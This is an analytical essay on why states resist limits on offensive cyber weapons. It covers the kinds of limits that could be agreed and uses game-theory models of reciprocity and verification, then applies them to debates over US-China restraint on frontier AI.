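# Why states resist limits on cyber weapons when they expect rivals not to reciprocate

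## What would a limit on cyber weapons restrict, and what counts as reciprocity?

Cyber arms control is the attempt by states to agree on limits to the software they use to disrupt or destroy one another's computer systems. Russia proposed a binding agreement at the United Nations in 1998. The talks that followed have produced voluntary standards of conduct and a permanent forum for discussion, but no treaty limits any state's offensive cyber weapons. In *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, the American analyst James A. Lewis estimates that perhaps as many as fifty countries now have offensive cyber capabilities.

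Mistrust is a common explanation for why states resist limits on cyber weapons. A government that gave up its weapons could not be sure that its rivals had done the same, so it keeps them, and its rivals reason the same way. This explanation is plausible, but there are others. How well it explains a state's resistance depends a good deal on the limit proposed, because a promise to spare hospitals would restrict a state very differently from a promise to build no weapons at all.

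### What a cyber weapon consists of

A cyber weapon is software meant to disrupt, damage or destroy computer systems or whatever those systems run, together with the access that delivers it. Herbert Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* (2016), divides it into penetration and payload. Penetration requires a route to the target, over the internet or through physical intrusion, and a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider make the system do something it should not. Many vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes, though an insider can plant one. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) distinguishes the vulnerability from the exploit, which is the code that takes advantage of it, and from the malware an intruder installs afterwards, which is Lin's payload. The payload might erase files, falsify data or interfere with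 machinery, and it can run at once or lie dormant first.

Stuxnet, the program that destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, illustrates how much a cyber weapon can require besides code. Many observers hold the United States, and possibly Israel, responsible. According to Lin, its makers first tested it at Dimona, the Israeli nuclear complex in the Negev desert. A weapon against machinery needs people who know the machinery, sometimes a faithful replica of it, and nearly always detailed, current information about the target, which often comes from earlier break-ins. Rid and McBurney (2012), in *Cyber-Weapons*, describe a spectrum from generic tools with little destructive potential to highly specific ones with a lot. The more specific and destructive weapons take more time, money and intelligence work to develop, and can probably hit fewer targets. Borghard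 and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, observe that some cyber weapons work only against the particular system they were built for.

A cyber weapon may stop working after it is used, because an attack usually exposes the vulnerability it relies on and someone repairs it. This risk is greatest for a weapon that uses a "zero-day", a vulnerability still unknown to the software's supplier. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, call this a "one-shot weapon". The term is a little too strong because, as Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the target must first notice the attack, then find the flaw, work out how the weapon operates, and write and install a repair. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, also treats the loss of effectiveness as varying with the type of vulnerability, access and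 payload, and with who is attacking and who is defending.

Even so, secrecy matters more for cyber weapons than for missiles. Missiles are just as dangerous after a rival has counted them, but a rival who learns the details of a cyber weapon can defeat it by patching the flaw it exploits. States therefore disclose very little about the cyber weapons they have.

### Attack and espionage

Intruders break into computers far more often to get information than to cause damage. Cyber espionage means entering a computer system to copy information without disrupting the system. Lin calls this exploitation and counts the tools for it as cyber weapons, which extends the term beyond software that does damage.

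The effects of a destructive attack are easy to tell apart from those of data theft. In August 2012 an attack wiped the data and operating systems of 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi national oil company. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that intruders had accessed the records of about 22 million government employees. A theft of that kind leaves the computers working as before.

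Spies and saboteurs can exploit the same flaw and get in the same way, and for Lin only the payload differs. A defender who discovers an intruder usually cannot tell whether it is a spy or a saboteur. An intruder with a working connection can also replace the payload remotely, so an operation that began as espionage can end as an attack. Some operations are both. The people who broke into Sony Pictures in 2014 copied unreleased films and private email, and also destroyed the operating systems on the company's machines. *Easier Said than Done* (2014), an article about the practical problems of a cyber operations lawyer, treats the distinction between espionage and attack as artificial.

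Any limit on cyber weapons has to account for espionage, because states have never agreed to stop spying on each other. Nearly every country forbids espionage in its domestic law, but international law does not, and UN negotiators routinely leave the subject off the agenda. A ban on intrusion would deprive governments of intelligence they value highly. If a ban covered only attacks, intruders could stay inside foreign networks, where they would only need to add a destructive payload to cause damage.

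### Four things a limit could cover

Arms control is an agreement between states that limits the possession, development, testing, deployment or use of weapons. It need not abolish any weapons, and Reinhold and Reuter note that a treaty can even set ceilings above what the parties currently own, so that both sides build up to a known balance. They list thirteen forms of arms control, from demilitarised zones to information exchange, and warn that many established approaches will not work for software. For cyber weapons, the main choice is whether to limit possession or development, use, targets, or sale or transfer.

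A limit on possession or development would be the broadest. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but no comparable treaty covers cyber weapons. The closest equivalent is a proposal by Microsoft that states exercise restraint in developing cyber weapons and ensure that any they develop are limited, precise and not reusable.

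A treaty limiting cyber weapons would first have to define them. Thomas Rid's definition, which a document at the National Security Archive adopts, depends on purpose and covers code that someone uses, or designs, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm. Reinhold and Reuter argue that tests of purpose and intended damage can be applied to malware only after its use, whereas a ban on possession has to classify the program beforehand. They prefer to measure technical properties of the software. Defenders also need offensive techniques to test their own networks, which further complicates a ban.

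Limits on the use of cyber weapons do not restrict the arsenals states hold. In May 2015 Russia and China signed an agreement on information security in which each promised to refrain from interference with the other's information resources, "including computer attacks". The researcher Elaine Korzak, whom Lin cites, thinks one could read the text as a ban on such attacks between the two countries.

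A limit on targets is narrower still, because it allows attacks in general and forbids only those on certain things. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids that provide services to the public, and not harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. In 2021, with the pandemic in mind, states emphasized hospitals and other medical services (text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal). The scope of this protection is unclear. The 2015 text does not define critical infrastructure, and each state decides what counts. Lin thinks the category covers well over half the economy in the United States. He also finds it hard to imagine that an American version of the rule would forbid a small attack on a single generator that powers a military facility.

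The Wassenaar Arrangement is an example of a limit on sale and transfer. Under it, 42 states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods. Each member applies the controls at its own discretion, and no member can veto another's sale. Russia is a member, but China and Israel were not as of 2019. Lin also noted that the controls cover the means of delivering a payload but not the payload itself, so a company could freely export a destructive program if it left out the part that breaks into the target's system.

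A government can reject one of these limits and accept another, as the United States did in 2015. That spring, its Department of Defense made it a strategic goal to build and maintain cyber options for use in a conflict. Within weeks, Secretary of State John Kerry endorsed a peacetime rule against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure.

### Treaties, norms and confidence-building measures

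Restraints also differ in how tightly they bind. A treaty creates legal obligations, while a norm is a shared standard of conduct, usually without legal force. The experts' recommendations of 2015 belong to a set of eleven norms that member states reaffirmed as "voluntary, non-binding" in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) states that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows, and it mentions further binding obligations only as a future possibility. UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that diplomats still do not always separate voluntary expectations from mandatory rules in the talks.

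A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Borghard and Lonergan call it "a step short of arms control". In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct voice line between senior officials for use in a cyber crisis. The UN's main effort of this kind is a worldwide directory of points of contact, which opened in May 2024, according to IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*.

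States' cyber operations are still subject to some international law. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and member states agree that it applies to what they do with computers, though they have not settled which cyber operations count as force. There are also binding conventions on cybercrime, but they deal with criminals and police cooperation and do not cover governments' own cyber weapons.

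### Reciprocity and its failures

Reciprocity means keeping a restraint on the condition that the other side keeps a matching one. A rival fails to reciprocate if it refuses to join the limit, joins but secretly breaches it, or openly withdraws.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty faced all of these problems. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their missiles within certain ranges, along with the launchers, and it let each side inspect the other. China was not a party, and critics argued that this made the treaty ineffective. Others accused Russia of undermining the treaty while still a party to it. The United States and Russia both left in 2019.

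Restraint can also break down step by step. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States soon revoked the visas of Russia's nuclear inspectors, and verification, the process of checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, stopped. The same year Russia withdrew from the treaty that capped heavy conventional weapons in Europe, and NATO suspended its participation.

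A state considering a limit would not weigh these risks equally. It can see from the start that a rival has stayed out, and it can decline to go first. It can also see a rival withdraw, though by then it may have dismantled its own weapons. A secret breach gives no such warning. Software that fits on any computer is easier to hide than missiles with launchers, so in this respect it is a far less promising subject for a treaty.

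Fear that rivals will not reciprocate may be only part of the reason there is no treaty. Borghard and Lonergan give four obstacles to cyber arms control: states cannot easily measure their relative strength, do not know what effects new techniques will have, would struggle to monitor compliance, and would struggle to punish a breach. Only the last two concern cheating. Two honest governments would still not know how to compare their arsenals. Lin adds that governments have never agreed that using a cyber weapon is wrong in itself, whereas they have a settled consensus that using a biological weapon is.

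In his RUSI commentary, Lewis judges that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations and that a treaty is even less attainable now than it was in 1998. Russia's delegation was still pressing for legally binding agreements at the UN in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report by NAIIS, a Russian information-security association. If Lewis is right, a government's call for a treaty is poor evidence that it would give anything up.

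Fear of non-reciprocity is what keeps a government from accepting a limit on cyber weapons if the government would sign once it was certain that its rival would join, comply and stay. In that case, better guarantees might persuade it. If it would still refuse, it has some other reason, perhaps the value of the weapons to it, and no assurance about the rival would change its decision.

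## When is it rational to refuse a limit that a rival may not keep?

A state may refuse a limit because it fears a rival will cheat or because it wants the weapons, and the two refusals look the same from outside. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when each is rational. It applies even to bitter rivals, since two states can each want an advantage over the other and still both prefer a world with fewer weapons. In the preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of arms control who had always thought of conflict and common interest as separable until the book showed that they can be parts of one structure.

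Suppose two states are considering a limit on cyber weapons. Each chooses either restraint (accepting the limit and keeping it) or arming (refusing it openly or breaking it secretly), without knowing the other's choice. The table lists a state's payoffs in two games. A payoff is a number for how much the state values an outcome.

| Outcome | What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
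| Arming alone (exploiting) | The state keeps its weapons and the rival gives them up | 5 | 3 |
| Mutual restraint | Both keep the limit | 3 | 4 |
| Mutual arming | Neither keeps the limit | 1 | 2 |
| Restraint alone (being exploited) | The state gives up its weapons and the rival does not | 0 | 0 |

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which can easily be applied to arms policy. A state that arms alone gets 5 because it can threaten or attack a rival that cannot respond in kind. If both states restrain themselves, each gets 3 because both save money and face less danger. If both arm, each gets 1 because both pay for weapons that give neither an advantage. A state that restrains itself alone gets 0 and is open to coercion.

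If the rival restrains itself, a state gets 5 by arming and 3 by restraining itself. If the rival arms, the state gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraining itself. Arming is better in both cases, so the state does not need to predict what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither armed.

Suppose a government's payoff is 3 if both it and its rival show restraint, 0 if only it does, 5 if only it arms, and 1 if both arm. If p is the chance that the rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 3p on average and arming is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Arming is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every value of p and grows as p rises. A government with these payoffs therefore has slightly more reason to arm when it trusts its rival to show restraint than when it does not.

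Officials may never make the comparisons that would show whether a real case has this structure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Britain would have built even if Russia had not, or wanted to build only because it feared Russia would.

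### The assurance game

In an assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best. The usual illustration is Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis retells. Hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and they would all rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one man chases a rabbit, the stag escapes and the men who stayed get nothing. So a hunter who suspects the others will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself.

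The payoffs in the table fit a state that wants cyber weapons mainly because its rival has them. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to this state. Arming alone is worth 3, because the state is safe but has paid for weapons it did not need. Mutual arming is worth 2, since it is costly and dangerous but leaves the state able to answer an attack. Restraint alone is again worth 0.

Restraint now has an average value of 4p, and arming has an average value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or when p is at least 2/3. If p is 1/2, the state should arm, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

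How confident a state needs to be that its rival will reciprocate depends heavily on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose the payoff from restraint alone is −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and p must be at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. A rival that was trustworthy enough at 75 percent no longer is, even though nothing about the rival has changed and the state values mutual restraint as much as before.

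Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the security dilemma, his term for a situation in which the means one state uses to protect itself make others less safe. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day is likely to chase a rabbit rather than help his companions hunt a stag, even if he prefers stag and trusts them. States also differ in how much a mistake would hurt them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see how trouble on the Continent developed because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong neighbours and could not safely wait. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. They disagreed about how much harm the United States would suffer if it held back and the Soviet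 Union did not, so people could have taken either side without disagreeing about Soviet intentions.

The chance p that a rival keeps a limit depends on whether it joins, complies and stays. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to join, 90 percent likely to comply if it joins, and 90 percent likely to stay if it complies. The chance of all three is about 73 percent. That is high enough to justify accepting the limit if restraint alone is worth 0 to the government, but too low if it is worth −4.

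A rival that also likes mutual restraint best might still arm because it misunderstands the situation or fears a third party. Jervis adds that voicing such a suspicion can make it come true, since people who learn that others distrust them have more reason to defect. Leaders also cannot bind their successors. Joint restraint and joint arming are both stable in this game. Once both states have armed, neither gains by disarming first, so they may stay armed even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

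### Conditional and unconditional refusal

A state refuses a limit conditionally when it rejects the limit only because it doesn't expect the rival to keep it, as in the assurance game when p is below the state's threshold. A state refuses unconditionally when it would reject the limit even if the rival were certain to keep it. States in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma do this, as do states that value their own cyber weapons for reasons unrelated to the rival's weapons.

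A state in the dilemma would still prefer mutual restraint, at 3, to mutual arming, at 1, so it would accept a limit that an outside authority could enforce on both sides at once, even though it would break one enforced only on the rival. Jervis notes that each player would give up the power to defect if the others lost it too. Axelrod rules this solution out by assuming that players cannot make enforceable commitments. That assumption suits international politics fairly well, because no authority can make the major powers disarm.

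It is hard to tell from a refusal alone why a state refused. One state may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where it does better by arming whatever its rival does, while the other has assurance-game payoffs and prefers restraint if its rival also holds back. The second state should then expect the first to arm, and should arm too. Both refuse the limit, and each can truthfully say that the other would not have kept it. But only the second would have signed if its rival had been willing to keep the limit.

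It is dangerous to misread why a rival refuses a limit. A government that sees every refusal as a sign of aggression may arm against a rival that was only afraid. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. In the 1930s, the British believed that Hitler had limited grievances and wanted security, so they offered concessions suited to a fearful state.

Inspection can help when a state refuses a limit only because it doubts that its rival will comply, since inspection raises p, the probability of compliance. If the state would refuse even when sure of compliance, the payoffs have to change. Suppose better defences cut the value of arming alone from 5 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint, worth 3, is then the best outcome, and the game becomes an assurance game in which restraint is rational whenever p is at least 1/2.

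Nuclear strategists of Schelling's generation had this kind of change in mind. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) traced a recent shift in thinking about arms control largely to a new interest in guarding against surprise attack. He left open whether rivals should negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. According to Jervis, some American analysts of the period even argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. If the Soviet Union had less to lose by holding back, it would have less reason to strike early.

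### The repeated dilemma and the chance of catching a cheat

Rivals usually face each other more than once. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of international cooperation, and that we need better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. States can enforce an agreement themselves by threatening to end it.

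Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round. Let T be the payoff for arming alone, R the payoff for mutual restraint and P the payoff for mutual arming. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. Axelrod, who writes w for this weight, says it is below 1 because people value later rewards less and because the relationship might end. If a period is a year and d is 0.9, a payoff next year counts nine tenths as much as the same payoff this year.

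Suppose each state restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, and then arms for good. Axelrod calls this permanent retaliation. He assumes that each player knows what the other did on the previous move, but a state can hide its software. So let q be the chance that a state detects the other's cheating in a given period.

Honest restraint brings R in every period. The total, R + dR + d²R and so on, is R/(1 − d). With R = 3 and d = 0.9, that is 30.

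Now consider a state that cheats for one period. It gains T − R at once. With probability q the rival detects this, and from the next period on the cheat receives P instead of R. That loss is R − P per period for ever, starting one period late, so its present value is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the immediate gain:

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

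Dividing both sides by everything that multiplies q gives the threshold:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The same threshold applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until its rival catches it, because the state faces the same trade-off in each period.

With d = 0.9 and the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 0.11. A one-in-nine chance of detection per period is therefore enough to deter cheating. At those odds, a cheat would have nearly an even chance of going six periods undetected, but the punishment is severe enough to make up for the poor surveillance.

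A larger payoff from cheating raises this threshold. If arming alone pays 21, the threshold becomes (0.1 × 18)/(0.9 × 2), which is exactly 1, so the rival must detect every violation immediately. Above 21, even perfect detection does not deter cheating. (A payoff of 21 breaks one of Axelrod's conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, since the two states would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both showing restraint, but arms rivals could hardly arrange that.) Impatience also raises the threshold. With the original payoffs, only certain detection would deter a state that gives next year half the weight of this year.

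When states face this choice repeatedly, expectations about the rival matter again, but now they concern how it will respond. A state with these payoffs would still cheat a rival that was certain to restrain itself regardless, but it would keep faith with one that reciprocates. Axelrod proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every rival strategy. For example, a player should always defect against a rival that always defects, but never against one that would answer a single defection by defecting forever.

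Trust also affects the decision to join. The payoff for being exploited does not appear in the threshold for q because the calculation assumed that the rival was honest at the start. Suppose the rival might be arming secretly from the first day, and each side has an even chance of catching the other in each period. Honest membership is worth 30 if the rival reciprocates and about 8 if it cheats. Signing and cheating is worth about 17 if the rival reciprocates and 10 if it cheats. Honest membership is then the better choice if the chance that the rival reciprocates is at least one in eight. If the payoff for being exploited is −4, that chance must be at least five in twelve. A state can therefore accept a partner it doubts if it expects to catch cheating soon and can survive being exploited until then.

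These results rest on assumptions that favour agreement. They assume that the relationship has no known end. Axelrod shows that if both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The results also assume that the payoffs stay the same each period, which excludes a breach so successful that the victim can no longer respond. Finally, they assume that both governments know the payoffs and that each believes the other's threat to arm for good. That threat might not be very believable, because after a breach both would still prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. They would be tempted to negotiate a new deal, and a government that expected this would be less deterred from cheating.

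The formula also leaves out false alarms, which end a pact that both sides were keeping. Let f be the chance of one in each period. An honest state now has less to protect, because its good behaviour may not save the agreement, and the threshold for q becomes

q ≥ f + (1 − d + df)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

where q is the chance that the pact ends after a period of cheating, for whatever reason. With f at 5 percent, d at 0.9 and the original payoffs, q must be at least 0.21 instead of 0.11. The value of honest membership falls from 30 to just under 24, and the pact lasts about twenty periods on average. A more suspicious inspector may catch more cheats but also accuse more honest states, so raising q by lowering the standard of proof can defeat its purpose. A shorter punishment would limit the damage from a mistake, although it would deter less.

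Some enemies have kept limits through reciprocity. During the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, even against orders. Axelrod attributes this to the static front, which kept the same small units facing each other for long periods. The soldiers also knew at once when the other side had started shooting in earnest. Violations are far harder to detect with cyber weapons, because states can hide them and because attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation, is difficult. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection among the factors that affect whether reciprocity can work.

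Jervis borrows a partial remedy from Schelling, splitting one large transaction into many small ones. The gain from any single breach (T − R in the formula) is then small compared with the value of continuing to cooperate, and a state that trusts the wrong partner loses little before it finds out. This would help less with a cyber weapon that a state could build in secret throughout and use at full strength on the first day of a war.

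### Relative gains

So far each state has been assumed to care only about its own payoff. States that might fight each other also care about relative gains, or how much a state gains from an agreement compared with its rival. A rival that saves money under a limit may spend it on other weapons.

Axelrod advises players not to envy the other player's success, since in his tournaments a strategy could do very well without ever beating its partner. That is good advice when players can't use their points against each other. Jervis similarly says that a state can benefit even from gains that go entirely to the other side, because they make the other side more likely to cooperate. But he adds that the gains must not make the other side more able to threaten the state, a condition that will often not be met in arms control.

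In the assurance game, a little envy is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose a state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction k of what its rival receives. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4k, while arming alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets 0. When k is above 1/4, arming alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At k = 0.3, for example, the state will refuse a limit even if the rival is sure to keep it. When k is below 1/4, the state will still accept a limit if it is confident enough that the rival will keep it, but envy raises the confidence it needs. At k = 0.1, the required chance p that the rival keeps the limit rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

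A lopsided agreement has the same effect even when the state cares less about its rival's gains. Suppose k is 0.15. If mutual restraint pays both states 4, the state values it at 3.4 and prefers it to arming alone. If it pays the rival 9 instead, the state values it at 2.65 and would rather arm, even though its own payoff is still 4. With cyber weapons, neither side would know how the gains were divided. Borghard and Lonergan named the difficulty of measuring relative strength as one of the obstacles, and a state that cannot compare arsenals may assume that any limit its rival proposes favours the rival.

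A concern for relative gains makes fear hard to distinguish from ambition. A government may sincerely want only safety from its rival and still refuse a limit whether or not the rival would keep it, because it thinks its safety depends on staying ahead.

### Is mutual restraint on AI rational for the United States and China?

The same games appear in a current dispute about artificial intelligence. In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued on the law and policy site Just Security that mutual restraint on frontier AI (the most capable systems) is the rational choice for both the United States and China (*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*). In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argued that governments can constrain the development and deployment of these systems in ways that inspectors and independent auditors can verify.

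In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is better for both states, but neither has a reason to choose restraint. In an assurance game, states do have a reason to choose it if they trust each other enough. Which game the two countries are playing depends on how they weigh the benefits of winning an arms race against the danger of the race itself.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models this choice as a race between two countries. Each is trying to build artificial general intelligence, which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can develop it at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff, A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only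 one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents disasters such as losing control of the system.

Suppose the winner of a race gets A, the loser gets B, and a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates wins with probability x. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c from the shared danger. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game. For instance, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 30.

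Even with a danger of 30, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Once the rival has accelerated, the danger exists anyway, and holding back only lowers the chance of winning. It follows from the model that restraint is rational when the chance that the rival restrains itself is at least the gain from racing divided by the shared danger. With a danger of 30, that threshold is 20/30, or two thirds, and with a danger of 100 it would be one in five. In this model, the case for restraint gets stronger as governments fear the technology more, but it always depends on what they expect from each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly treats restraint as rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

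Martin and Kelly's claim would hold without any trust if a second racer added enough danger. Abraham and colleagues assume the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they mention changing this as a possible extension. Suppose one racer creates a danger of 30 and two create a danger of 55. Joining a race that the rival has already started would then add 25 to the danger for a gain of only 20, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Whether a second racer would add that much danger is an empirical question, and both governments would have to answer it the same way. If one of them thought the danger was small, it would race, and the other would have to keep to its restraint anyway.

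Other writers disagree about the payoffs. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), consider the competition closer to a stag hunt than to a race, because the reward for cooperating consists partly of avoiding mistakes such as a spiral of escalation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which they think is why the United States, China and others invest so much in it. A larger difference between winning and losing makes the game more like a prisoner's dilemma.

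Relative gains make the claim harder to defend. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place, and recommends that the United States use the threat of slowing China down to obtain a mutual deal. A commentary in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two countries are in the race, because cooperation can bring both to powerful AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. The two positions are compatible. A freeze suits rivals who are level and the leader of an uneven race, but the country behind has reason to refuse it even if it is sure the leader would comply.

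Countries could have reason to show restraint if they faced the dilemma repeatedly, and the verification that Martin and Kelly propose would then matter a great deal. But general intelligence may arrive only once, so Abraham and colleagues let the game end when one country succeeds. Long-term cooperation remains possible if success in any one round is unlikely and both countries gain more, before either succeeds, from mutual caution than from mutual racing. As success becomes more likely, the threat of future punishment deters less. A country that expects to finish within a year has little to fear from retaliation the year after, so auditors would have to discover the acceleration while the other country still had time to catch up.

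## What would states lose by giving up offensive cyber capabilities?

Governments use offensive cyber capabilities to spy, to put pressure on other countries without going to war, and to support ordinary military operations. Much of the value of these capabilities has little to do with a rival's cyber weapons, so a state might refuse to give them up even if it were certain its rival would do the same.

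Suppose that, in the assurance game, cyber weapons are worth an extra amount, v, to a state whatever its rival does. Arming alone is then worth 3 + v and mutual arming 2 + v, while mutual restraint is still worth 4. The state should accept a limit only if the chance that the rival keeps it is at least (2 + v)/3. When v is 0, that is two thirds, as before. When v is 0.5, it is about 83 percent, and when v is above 1, no degree of confidence is enough. A government with a moderate v will therefore look more distrustful than it is, because it demands more assurance than fear of the rival alone would justify.

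### What the weapons are for

Espionage is probably the hardest use of these capabilities to give up, because banning tools for attack would also ban many tools for spying. In *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had worked in the US Justice and Defense Departments, expected the United States to keep every tool its National Security Agency (NSA) has for breaking into foreign systems. He adds that even disclosing its capabilities would harm a state, because revealing how it can attack also reveals much about how it spies.

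The US presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which concerns foreign criminal groups, defines "cyber surveillance" to include collecting information for later disruptive operations. The definition also covers temporary disruption that aids surveillance, as long as it isn't intended to cause physical effects or make the infrastructure less usable. A government that applied the same definition to operations against rival states could accept a ban on attacks and continue preparing for them.

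But espionage also gives states a reason not to attack. In a paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen point out that a destructive attack can ruin a long-running intelligence operation. A state would therefore lose less intelligence under a ban on using cyber weapons than under a ban on having them.

Cyber weapons also give governments options between protest and war. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber, a wave of attacks overloaded the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and government bodies. Valeriano and Jensen see this as a substitute for something worse, such as a Russian missile strike on Turkish bases. The Obama administration likewise tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests by attacking the systems that control and guide the missiles. The operations did not stop the programme, but they did not lead to fighting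 either. A leader without such options would have to choose between a weaker response and a more dangerous one. How much that matters depends on the alternative, since a government can also use an easy, deniable option when it would otherwise have let the matter drop.

For a weaker state, cyber weapons can partly make up for inferior conventional forces. Goldsmith suggests that Iran or North Korea might want to keep the threat of shutting down the American electricity grid even if that left its own grid in more danger. Even if both sides kept a promise to give up cyber weapons, the United States would still have its aircraft carriers. The political science site Good Authority notes that cyber weapons are also cheap by military standards, because a cyber facility needs only talented people and good computers. But Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, a doctoral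 thesis covering 194 countries from 2000 to 2017, found that countries with more technical resources, such as programming skill, were more likely to acquire military cyber units. A poor state may also be unable to get the intelligence it would need to black out a particular grid.

A ban on cyberattacks also protects some countries more than others, depending on how much they rely on their networks. In 2011 Goldsmith thought the United States arguably had more to lose from attacks and theft than any other country, because it was among the most dependent on the internet and had more of its wealth in connected systems. A less connected rival would get less protection from the same ban. If it cares about relative gains, it may prefer to have no ban, which would leave both countries exposed but the United States more so.

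States may also be unwilling to give up a weapon before they know what it can do. When many governments agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, armies had long experience of them and could judge what they were losing. But states do sometimes accept limits earlier, as when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited weapons of mass destruction in orbit before anyone relied on them there. Artificial intelligence has made the future of cyber weapons harder to predict. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, describes software agents that plan, recover from failure and pursue a goal without step-by-step direction, and that anyone can copy cheaply. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) promises to adopt such agents quickly for both network defence and disruption. A government that expects its cyber weapons to become much more useful within a few years would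 give up more by signing a ban than the weapons' record so far suggests.

Finally, governments disagree about what a weapon is. An information security agreement by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group whose members then included Russia and China, listed two threats that don't involve damage to computers: the dominance of some countries in the "information space", and the spread of information harmful to a state's political system or its "spiritual, moral, and cultural environment". Goldsmith contrasts this with American practice. The United States subsidised tools that helped activists get round censorship and considered them benign, while China equated them with the intrusion into Google that Washington was complaining about. A promise to stop hostile activity online would therefore require Washington to give up something it regards as support for free speech, and full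 compliance by China would not make that more acceptable.

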